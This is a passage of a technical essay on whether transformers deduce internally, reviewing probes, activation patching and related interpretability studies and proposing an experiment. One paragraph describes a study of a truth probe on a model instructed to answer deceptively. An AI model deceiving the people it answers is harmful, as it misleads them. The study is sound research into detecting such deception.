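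These layers are unlikely to be where the model works out validity. A head calculates its queries and keys from the stream that enters its layer:

$$q^{\top}k=(W_Q h_a)^{\top}(W_K h_s),$$

where $h_a$ is the hidden state at the word "true" or "false", $h_s$ is the one at the end of the statement, and $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the head's own weights. If the result separates valid conclusions from invalid ones in layer 22, much of the work must already have happened in earlier layers. The head is in effect a probe that the model itself has learned. Tulchinskii and colleagues also acknowledge that their score leaves out the value vectors, so it doesn't show what the head passes on.

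### Provability at every token and layer

*The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* describes a grid for multi-step problems with a known solution. Vompa and Tammet trained small transformers from scratch to judge whether a query was provable from facts and rules such as $A \land B \to C$, with one to three premises per rule. The depth $\delta$ of a problem is the number of rounds of rule application needed to derive the query or, if the query is unprovable, the number of rounds until nothing new follows. Training covered depths up to six.

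Their probe learns nothing from labels. It uses the weights with which the model itself chooses between "provable" and "unprovable" at the end, and applies them to earlier layers. Since the stream changes its orientation from layer to layer, Vompa and Tammet first look for the rotation (or reflection) that best matches the hidden states $H_\ell$ of layer $\ell$ to those of the final layer:

$$R_\ell=\arg\min_{R^{\top}R=I}\ \lVert H_\ell R-H_L\rVert_F .$$

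This is the orthogonal Procrustes method. A rotation preserves all distances and angles, so it can't separate problems that the hidden states don't already separate, and the probe can't memorise rules. The rotation still depends partly on the answer, because the final hidden states contain the model's verdict, and the best rotation may align that verdict with anything in an earlier layer that correlates with it, such as the number of rules.

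Vompa and Tammet weakened such clues in the training data by adding pairs of nearly identical problems with opposite answers. In one dataset, this reduced the correlation between provability and the number of rules from 0.28 to 0.02. The correlation with how often the query appears in the problem fell from 0.43 to 0.08.

In an eight-layer model, when every rule had three premises, the probe's confidence in the right answer settled at about layer $\delta$ for a problem with $\delta$ steps. When every rule had one premise, it settled at about layer $\log_2\delta$, rounded up, so a six-step problem took three layers. Vompa and Tammet suggest that the model was merging rules. With the fact $A$ and the rules $A \to B$, $B \to C$, $C \to D$ and $D \to E$, taking one step per layer and merging rules would work as follows.

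| Layer | One step at a time | Merging rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $B$ | $A \to C$, $B \to D$, $C \to E$ |
| 2 | $C$ | $A \to E$, and so $E$ |
| 3 | $D$ | |
| 4 | $E$ | |

Merging is impractical when rules have many premises. Combining a three-premise rule with the rules for each of its premises can produce a rule with nine premises. The accuracy of shallower models fits this account. On five-step problems, a two-layer model was right 84% of the time when rules had one premise and 60% when they had three. An eight-layer model was right 98% and 90% of the time. Two layers can't take five steps one at a time, so the 84% must come from merging, from remaining statistical clues or from both.

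Neither procedure fits all the results. A model that took one step per layer would need only six layers for six steps, but Vompa and Tammet needed models with up to 128 layers before direct answers were as accurate as written reasoning. Merging rules doesn't explain why intermediate statements became easier to decode as provable in the deeper models, since combining $A \to B$ and $B \to C$ into $A \to C$ never establishes $B$. They conclude that a model may mix methods and spread one deduction over many layers, in which case the deduction can't be located in any single layer.

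Adding MLPs to the eight-layer models gave no consistent improvement, so attention alone could do most of what these problems required. Letting the problem's tokens attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones raised the accuracy of direct answers by about 8 percentage points on average, which suggests that the order of premises hinders left-to-right models. However, these are toy models whose inputs explicitly label each token as a fact, premise, conclusion or query, and large language models don't get those labels.

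### What the order of appearance proves

If a model deduces one step at a time, each premise should become decodable at an earlier layer than the conclusion that depends on it. Finding that order is some evidence of step-by-step deduction, but other processes also produce the same order.

| Order on the curves | Deduction that would produce it | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Premise first | One step at a time | The model recalls a fact about the premise, or the conclusion is harder to decode |
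| Both together | Several steps in parallel, or steps too close together for the grid | The probe works out the conclusion, or both labels rely on the same clue |
| Conclusion first | Merged rules that skip an intermediate step | The conclusion has fewer labels or is easier to decode |

Recall is the most serious problem for the first row. A model might recognise "German Shepherd" at layer 6 and retrieve "carnivore" from its weights at layer 8 without concluding anything about Gordon.

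The number of labels can reverse the order in which two conclusions appear across layers. Suppose the hidden states at layer 5 distinguish dogs from cats but not one breed of dog from another. A probe for eight broad groups could do well there, while a probe for 753 breeds would do badly until a later layer. "Carnivore" would then appear at an earlier layer than "German Shepherd" because it is the coarser distinction. A fair comparison needs labels of equal number and difficulty, which is easy to arrange with invented categories. Comparing the layers at which each curve reaches half of its own total rise also helps, because a fixed threshold favours the easier labels.

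The explicit and implicit frames in the FrameNet experiment peak together, so this result belongs in the second row, and any of the explanations there could account for it.

Varying the number of deduction steps across problems gives stronger evidence than the order in which conclusions appear within a single problem. A researcher would keep the text the same length by replacing unneeded rules with irrelevant ones, then measure how many layers later the final conclusion appears as the chain grows.

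| Steps needed | Extra layers, one step at a time | Extra layers, merging rules | Extra layers, word association |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 6 | 5 | 3 | 0 |

Extra layers are counted relative to a one-step problem. Association predicts no delay as long as the same words appear in every version, so any steady increase in delay would count against it. The predictions for the two kinds of deduction differ only from four steps onwards, and telling them apart requires measuring every layer.

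Existing language models may not manage many deductive steps in a single pass. Vompa and Tammet tested open models of about 30 billion parameters, including Qwen 3, and asked for an answer without written steps. In one of their datasets, accuracy was at chance from depth two onwards. In the other, it fell below 70% beyond depth two. Qwen 3 was right more than 90% of the time when it wrote out its reasoning, so it could apply the rules, but not reliably within one pass. Larger models may manage more steps, but a researcher should establish how many a model can do before looking for them in its layers.

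Facts that a model has to retrieve from its weights, like those about German Shepherds, may be even harder to combine. In *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025) trained a 12-layer transformer on single facts about a thousand invented entities. They also trained it on questions that combined two facts, such as where someone's employer has its headquarters, but only for 90% of the entities. Without written steps, the model answered every combined question correctly for those entities and none for the other 10%, although it had trained on all the single facts. It had presumably memorised the combinations. A probe tested only on that 90% could still find the right answer at some layer, and its curve might look just like that of a model that had combined the two facts.

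## Whether the model uses what the probe reads

Suppose a probe reads "dax" accurately from the hidden state at the last "Gordon". Later layers may still ignore it. Every attention head and MLP starts by multiplying the hidden state by its own weights, and anything that all the later weights cancel out can't affect the output, however easily a probe finds it. Testing for use means changing the hidden state and checking the model's output. (Schouten and colleagues changed hidden states too, but measured the effect only with a probe.)

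The test also needs an output that depends on the conclusion. The model can continue "Here is Gordon" without using the word "dax", so the text has to include something more, for instance a question about Gordon. But the model might then draw the conclusion only because of the question.

### Activation patching on a pair of prompts

Activation patching copies part of a model's internal state from one run into another. It needs two prompts that differ in one premise and have the same number of tokens.

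- Clean: "Every wug is a dax. Every blick is a fep. Gordon is a wug. Is Gordon a dax or a fep? Gordon is a"
- Altered: the same text with "Gordon is a blick" in place of "Gordon is a wug"

The right answer changes from "dax" to "fep". The procedure has three steps.

1. Run the model on both prompts and store its internal values.
2. Run it on the clean prompt again, but replace one value with its counterpart from the altered run. This can be a token's hidden state after some layer, or the output of one attention head. The model then computes everything downstream of the replacement as usual.
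3. Measure how far the answer has moved from "dax" towards "fep".

The usual measure is based on logits, the scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before softmax turns them into probabilities. Let $\Delta$ be the logit of "fep" minus the logit of "dax". The normalised effect is

$$E=\frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}}-\Delta_{\text{clean}}}{\Delta_{\text{altered}}-\Delta_{\text{clean}}}.$$

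$E$ is 0 if the patch changes nothing and 1 if the patch has the same effect as altering the prompt. If $\Delta$ is −3 on the clean prompt, 3 on the altered one and 1.5 after the patch, $E$ is 4.5/6 = 0.75. Hong, Dikkala and colleagues (2024) use this normalisation in *A Implies B* to find the parts of language models that solve small logic problems.

The choice of prompt pair limits what patching can find. In a left-to-right model, every token before "wug" has the same hidden state in both runs, so patching those tokens changes nothing. Patching a head that only carries the rules forward also has no effect, because both prompts contain the same rules. To find that head, one would use a pair that swaps "dax" and "fep" in the rules and keeps the fact the same.

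Patching a state can have a large effect whether or not the state contains the conclusion. Patching "wug" in an early layer transfers a premise, from which the model can compute the new answer, while patching the last token in the last layer transfers the finished answer. Both can have an effect close to 1. A probe can help tell these cases apart because it tests what the state contains.

The direction of copying also affects which heads look important. Suppose two heads both carry the conclusion and either one is enough. Copying an altered value into one of them leaves the clean answer unchanged, so that head looks unimportant, but restoring one head's clean value in an altered run may bring the clean answer back. If the model needs both heads because each carries one premise, altering one changes the answer, and restoring only one does not bring it back.

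### Erasing or shifting a probe's direction

Patching a whole hidden state replaces everything in it. A narrower intervention changes only the part that a linear probe reads. If $w$ is the probe's direction, scaled to length one, researchers can erase it or shift the state along it:

$$h' = h-(w^{\top}h)\,w \qquad\text{or}\qquad h' = h+\lambda w.$$

Erasing a probe's direction may leave the information it reads in the hidden state. Suppose two numbers in the hidden state are $y+n$ and $n$, where $y$ is 1 if Gordon is a dax and 0 if not, and $n$ varies for unrelated reasons. A probe that subtracts the second from the first recovers $y$ exactly. Erasing its direction replaces both numbers with their average, $n+y/2$. The probe now returns 0 for every sentence, but both numbers still depend on $y$, and a later layer could use them. If the model's answer stayed the same after the erasure, that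 would be weak evidence that the model doesn't use the conclusion.

The opposite error can occur if the same direction also helps to encode which word comes next, because erasing it can then change the answer for a reason unrelated to daxes. Shifting or erasing random directions by the same amount shows how much damage any change of that size does, but a random direction is less likely than a probe's direction to carry something important.

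Patching a single component can miss a real effect if backup components compensate for it. In Mistral-7B, groups of four attention heads share their keys and values, and Hong and colleagues point out that the other heads in a group can preserve the answer when only one is patched. When they patched whole groups, they found that a group in layer 9 mattered more than it had appeared to when they patched its heads individually.

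Finally, an intervention can create a hidden state that no text would produce. Setting a head's output to zero is a common example, since zero may be far from the head's normal values. Replacing the output with its average, or with a value from another run, reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because the replacement value may never occur together with the rest of the state.

### Probes and patches in a three-layer model

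Hong and colleagues combined probes with interventions in a transformer small enough to study closely. Each problem contains two separate chains of rules, some facts and a question. A short example is "A or B implies C. D implies E. A is true. B is false. D is true. What is the truth value of C?" The model has to write a minimal proof that starts with the relevant fact. Here, the proof is that A is true and A or B implies C, so C is true. The small model, which had three layers of three attention heads and no MLPs, learned a version with longer chains and got every test problem right.

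When the question concerned the plain chain (without "and" or "or"), a linear probe on the second layer identified the fact that starts the proof with over 97% accuracy. When the question concerned the other chain, probes for the plain chain's starting fact reached at most 32.7% at any layer from the question onwards, about the same as guessing among the problem's three facts. The model seems to have computed only what it needed to answer the question.

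The second layer also sends the third a signal about which chain the question concerns. Hong and colleagues estimated the signal's direction by averaging the second layer's attention output over 1,000 questions about the plain chain. When they subtracted this average on other such questions, the model consistently began a proof for the wrong chain, with a correct first step for that chain. When they added the average on questions about the "and/or" chain, the third layer put more than 95% of its attention on the question's variable, as it does for plain chains. Yet in more than 90% of these cases the model failed to name the plain chain's starting fact. The probe results suggest that it failed because it had never worked that fact out, and the added direction changed the third layer's attention without supplying the fact.

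A probe could also tell "and" from "or" in the second layer with over 98% accuracy. To test whether the model used this information, Hong and colleagues replaced the second-layer hidden state at the last token of the prompt with the one from a problem that differed only in its connective. Accuracy fell from 100% to 71%. This effect is larger than it seems, because the connective changes the correct first word only when one of the two relevant facts is true and the other false. If that happens in half the problems, accuracy would have fallen only to about 50% even if the model relied completely on the patched state.

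### Rules, facts and decisions in larger models

Hong and colleagues then studied Gemma-2-9B, Gemma-2-27B and Mistral-7B, giving them a few solved examples but no further training. They tested the two smaller models only on problems with "or". Gemma-2-9B wrote correct proofs about 83% of the time and Mistral about 70%. Changing the question, for instance from C to E, changed the first word of the proof. Patching attention heads between the two versions revealed four groups with different roles. The table lists one head from each group in Gemma-2-9B.

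| Role | Layer | Where the head's attention goes |
|---|---|---|
| Locates the rule | 19 | Over 85% to the conclusion of the rule in question |
| Moves the rule's information to the end of the prompt | 23 | About 50% to the question's variable |
| Retrieves the fact | 26 | About 60% to the sentence with the right fact |
| Chooses the first word | 30 | About 80% to the variable that starts the proof |

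Attention weights alone don't show what a head contributes, so Hong and colleagues tested the roles separately. In one test they swapped the positions of the two rules, which leaves the right answer unchanged. They then patched only the keys that heads use to find the rules. Patching the keys of the rule-locating heads had the largest effect, pushing the model towards the answer for the wrong rule, as expected if those heads look up a rule by its position.

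They also tested whether these heads were enough. They let 13 of the model's 672 heads respond to the actual question and fixed the others at their values for the altered question. The model recovered 94% of its normal preference for the right first word. When the decision heads were fixed too, it preferred the wrong word as strongly as when all heads were fixed. Fixing the fact-processing heads instead left only 17% of the normal preference. The MLPs ran freely throughout, so the test doesn't show that attention alone produces the answer.

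None of these heads produces the conclusion. The decision heads determine where the proof starts, because its first word names the relevant fact. The model states the truth value of C only after writing out that fact and the rule, so by then it can read both premises from its own text.

Hong and colleagues describe the larger models as "lazy" because most of the processing seems to happen after the question. If so, a probe on "Every wug is a dax. Gordon is a wug. Here is Gordon." might find nothing, even in a model that could answer a question about Gordon correctly. The attention patterns support this description, since heads attend to the rules and facts again after the question. But patching between two prompts that differ only in the question can't rule out earlier processing, because both runs are identical up to that point.

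### Evaluating an expression

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used prompts that the model must complete immediately with the conclusion. For example, the answer to "A is True, B is False, C = (¬A or ¬B). C is" is "True", and changing B to "True" changes the answer to "False". The dataset covers 11 kinds of logical rule, with one or two steps. They tested Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

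Chen and colleagues restored clean hidden states in the altered run, one token at a time. In Qwen3-8B, the effect was largest at the fact's truth value in early layers, at the end of the expression in middle layers and at the last token of the prompt in late layers. The end of the expression comes before the words "C is", so the model already holds information that determines the answer before it reaches the query. This information could be the value of C, which would be a conclusion drawn before the query, or just a copy of the value of B. Patching can't distinguish these possibilities, but a probe for C could help if the dataset varies B independently of C.

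Each one-step prompt has only one expression to evaluate, so what comes next is fairly predictable. A model might evaluate that expression before it is asked to, but begin only after reading the question in the problems by Hong and colleagues, which have two chains.

Fact tokens also mattered in later layers, especially on harder problems. Across the four models, a rule's difficulty correlated at 0.45 with the effect of patching the facts in these layers. Chen and colleagues interpret this as models going back to the facts when a problem is hard. If so, a probe could stop detecting a conclusion at one position while the model derives it again from the premises.

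In one study, researchers grouped attention heads by attention pattern and removed them by replacing their outputs with an average. In Qwen3-14B, removing 64 heads that look up facts lowered the gap between the probabilities of the right and wrong answers by 0.74, while removing 64 heads with no assigned role raised it by 0.04. The roles were less distinct in Mistral, where removing random heads also did serious damage, and in Llama, where removing eight heads of any role did about as much damage as removing 64.

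All the analyses used only pairs in which the model answered both prompts correctly, so the results don't show how the models fail. With facts first, such pairs made up about 75% of the total for Qwen3-8B but only 35% for Mistral.

### Written deductions

*Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning* (Nguyen, Dang and Inoue, 2026) studies models that write out a chain of inferences in a symbolic format. At each step the model chooses one or more known facts and a rule, then writes the new fact that follows. The models, which included Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, were mainly unsure about which fact to use, whether to add another and which rule to apply. They were usually confident about the new fact, probably because it can be copied from the chosen rule.

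Patching showed that heads that read facts and rules tend to be in earlier layers than heads that make the choices. Of the heads that make the choices, those that match facts to a rule's conditions came first, in the middle layers. Patching a single head in Llama changed the probability of the right rule by more than 30 percentage points.

Nguyen and colleagues also used path patching to measure how information passes between heads. They altered one head's output, recorded the resulting output of a later head, and inserted only that later output into a clean run. The change in the answer shows how much of the first head's influence passes through the second.

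Zeroing about 3% of the heads reduced the accuracy of individual steps on the paper's synthetic problems almost to zero, and hurt performance on PrOntoQA far more than zeroing random heads did. But zeroing the whole set also hurt performance on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, considerably more than zeroing the same number of random heads, so the heads are not specific to deduction. Zeroing them at every token may also have disrupted the models in ways unrelated to the heads' normal role.

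*Deductive Logic in Language Models* (Maltoni and Ferrara, 2026) describes a simpler model that performs a similar task. The model has two layers with one attention head each and no MLPs. Given five rules such as "A → B" and a query such as "A → F", it writes the chain of rules from A and then a 1 or a 0 for whether the chain reaches F.

After writing "A →", the model has to find B. The first layer copies each rule's left-hand letter onto the position of its right-hand letter. The second layer then searches for a position marked with A and copies the letter there, which is B. This mechanism is called an induction head. A similar search finds the next rule, which starts with B. On new problems, the second layer put over 99% of its attention on the correct position for both searches. At the end, the model checks whether F is on the right-hand side of any rule it has written.

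This is close to the lookup described earlier as a possible substitute for modus ponens. It works for any letters in the expected positions, but the model has never had to tell "every" from "no". Maltoni and Ferrara inspected attention and decoded internal vectors without changing them, so they didn't test causation directly, though the information could take few other routes in such a small model.

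They also trained a six-layer model to find a path through a tree, where the first output depends on the whole path. That model works backwards from the target, one link per layer, and stores the intermediate points in the hidden state of the prompt's last token.

| | Rule lookup | Fact retrieval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues, Gemma-2-9B | Layers 19 to 23, at the question's variable | Layers 24 to 26, at the end of the prompt | In the written proof, after fact and rule |
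| Chen and colleagues, four models | Middle layers, within the expression | Early layers, and again in middle to late layers | Late layers, at the last token |
| Nguyen and colleagues, four models | Middle layers for matching conditions, later for choosing a rule | Before the choice of fact | In the written chain, after the rule |
| Maltoni and Ferrara, two layers | Second layer, at each written step | No separate facts | In the written chain, then a final check |
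| Maltoni and Ferrara, six layers | One link per layer, at the last token | No separate facts | In the hidden state, before any output |

Hong and colleagues place rule lookup before fact retrieval, while Chen and colleagues find that facts matter first. These results are compatible because a model has to process the words of a fact in early layers before any head can retrieve it, and Chen and colleagues also find fact-retrieving heads in the middle and late layers.

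The studies' findings agree less about the conclusion, largely because their models had to produce different outputs. In three of the five rows, the model writes out its steps, so it has little need to hold the conclusion in a hidden state beforehand. The rows where the model must answer without writing steps provide the most relevant evidence for a logic probe.

### When reading and use come apart

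*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) compared reading and steering in Pythia models of six sizes, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters. Xun trained linear probes on each size at eight stages of the model's training, then shifted hidden states along each probe's direction. The tasks involved answer formats, distractors and prior biases, not deduction. The probes separated the two classes almost perfectly from the earliest stage. In 43 of the 48 combinations of size and stage, shifting along the probe's direction had no more effect than shifting along random directions. The shift had a significant effect opposite to the intended one in four early combinations, and the intended effect in one.

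With 48 tests and a threshold of two standard deviations, about two results would be significant by chance, so the five significant results are weak evidence. The 43 null results also call for caution. Random variation in the measurements grew with model size, and for the two largest models it was about twice the largest effect found anywhere in the study, so the tests could have missed a small real effect there. The near-perfect scores for barely trained models are also suspicious. The probes may have picked up something close to the surface of the prompt, which would not have been useful to the models in that form.

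Xun's conclusion about steering is narrow. A null result for one direction at one place doesn't show that the model makes no use of the information, because a direction that works well for reading the information may work poorly for changing it.

A probe can also read some information that the model uses and some that it doesn't. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) analyzed a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, with the model instructed to answer factual questions deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned set. They ranked the features by how closely each aligned with the probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features.

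| Features removed | Answers that changed | Change in the probe's output |
|---|---|---|
| 16 on both lists | 13% | 5% |
| 16 on the probe's list only | 6% | 24% |
| 16 at random | 1% | not compared here |

The features most important to the probe were therefore not the most important to the answer. The gap was smaller on held-out data, where removing 28 features from each group changed 12.2% and 8.5% of answers. Part of the gap is unsurprising, since Tiwari and colleagues chose the shared features partly for their estimated influence on the answer. All outputs were still valid answers, so the changes didn't come from a general breakdown. Nearly all the changes were from "True" to "False", regardless of which was correct, so removing the features biased the model towards "False" rather than making its answers more honest.

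Even the features on the probe's list alone changed six times as many answers as random ones, so the result doesn't support dismissing probes altogether. But it does mean that a probe's largest weights are a poor guide to what the model uses.

### A design that joins the Logic Tensor Probe to patching

A Logic Tensor Probe could be combined with patching to test whether a model draws a conclusion and then relies on it. The design below is a proposal, and all its numbers are invented. The basic text is

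"Every wug is a dax. Every blick is a fep. Gordon is a wug. Here is Gordon. Every dax sings. Every fep swims. Does Gordon sing or swim? Gordon"

The model should continue with "sings". A question about singing is better than one about daxes because shifting a hidden state towards "dax" might make only the word "dax" more likely. The shift should make "sings" more likely only if the model treats Gordon as a dax.

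Two alterations change the answer to "swims". One replaces "Gordon is a wug" with "Gordon is a blick". The other keeps the original fact but swaps "dax" and "fep" in the first two rules. As before, the probe trains only on stated memberships and then stays fixed. The experiment has four steps.

1. Keep the problems that the model answers correctly in both the clean and the altered version, and report how many it fails.
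2. At one layer, replace the hidden states of the altered sentence with those from the altered run.
3. At a later layer, read the truth degree of "Gordon is a dax" from the "Gordon" in "Here is Gordon". The patch must not touch this token directly, or the probe would only be reading what the experimenter put there.
4. Record the model's answer, and calculate the normalised effect on both the truth degree and the answer.

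If the truth degree is 0.9 in the clean run, 0.1 in the altered run and 0.3 after the patch, the effect on the probe is (0.9 − 0.3)/(0.9 − 0.1) = 0.75. Repeating the patch at every layer shows at which layer each effect disappears, because patching a premise stops working once the relevant information has moved to later tokens.

| Truth degree | Answer | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | Changes | The model uses the conclusion, or the premise affects both separately |
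| Changes | Stays | The model ignores this copy of the conclusion, or has a backup |
| Stays | Changes | The model works out the answer after the question, or the probe misses the conclusion |
| Stays | Stays | The patch came too late, or other tokens still carry the original premise |

The measurement should be the truth degree of the conclusion, not of the rule "if Gordon is a wug, he is a dax". Suppose the alteration lowers the truth degrees of both "wug" and "dax" from 0.9 to 0.1. With the Reichenbach implication, the rule's satisfaction score would be 0.91 both before the change (1 − 0.9 + 0.81) and after it (1 − 0.1 + 0.01), even though the model had reversed its conclusion.

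When both the truth degree and the answer change, a further intervention can test whether the answer depends on the state that the probe reads. Let $P$ be the projection onto the directions that the probe uses to distinguish "dax" from "fep". At the "Gordon" in "Here is Gordon", replace only that part of the clean hidden state:

$$h' = h_{\text{clean}}+P\,(h_{\text{altered}}-h_{\text{clean}}).$$

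Gordon is still a dax in all the premises. If the model now answers "swims", the swapped part influenced the answer. The control is a change of the same size along random directions. This step is simplest with linear predicates and a probe that reads a single token. The published probe's MLPs have no single direction to swap, and adjusting a hidden state until their output changes might not change anything the model uses.

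The reverse test alters the premise again but holds the part that the probe reads for the conclusion at its clean value. If patching the premise has an effect of 0.8 on the answer, but only 0.2 with that part held fixed, then about 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 75% of the effect depends on that part. If the effect stays at 0.8, the model may be going back to the premises after the question, as the larger models in Hong and colleagues' work seem to do. Holding the same part fixed at later layers and tokens would test for other copies of the conclusion, but each extra change makes it more likely that the model is in a state that no text would produce.
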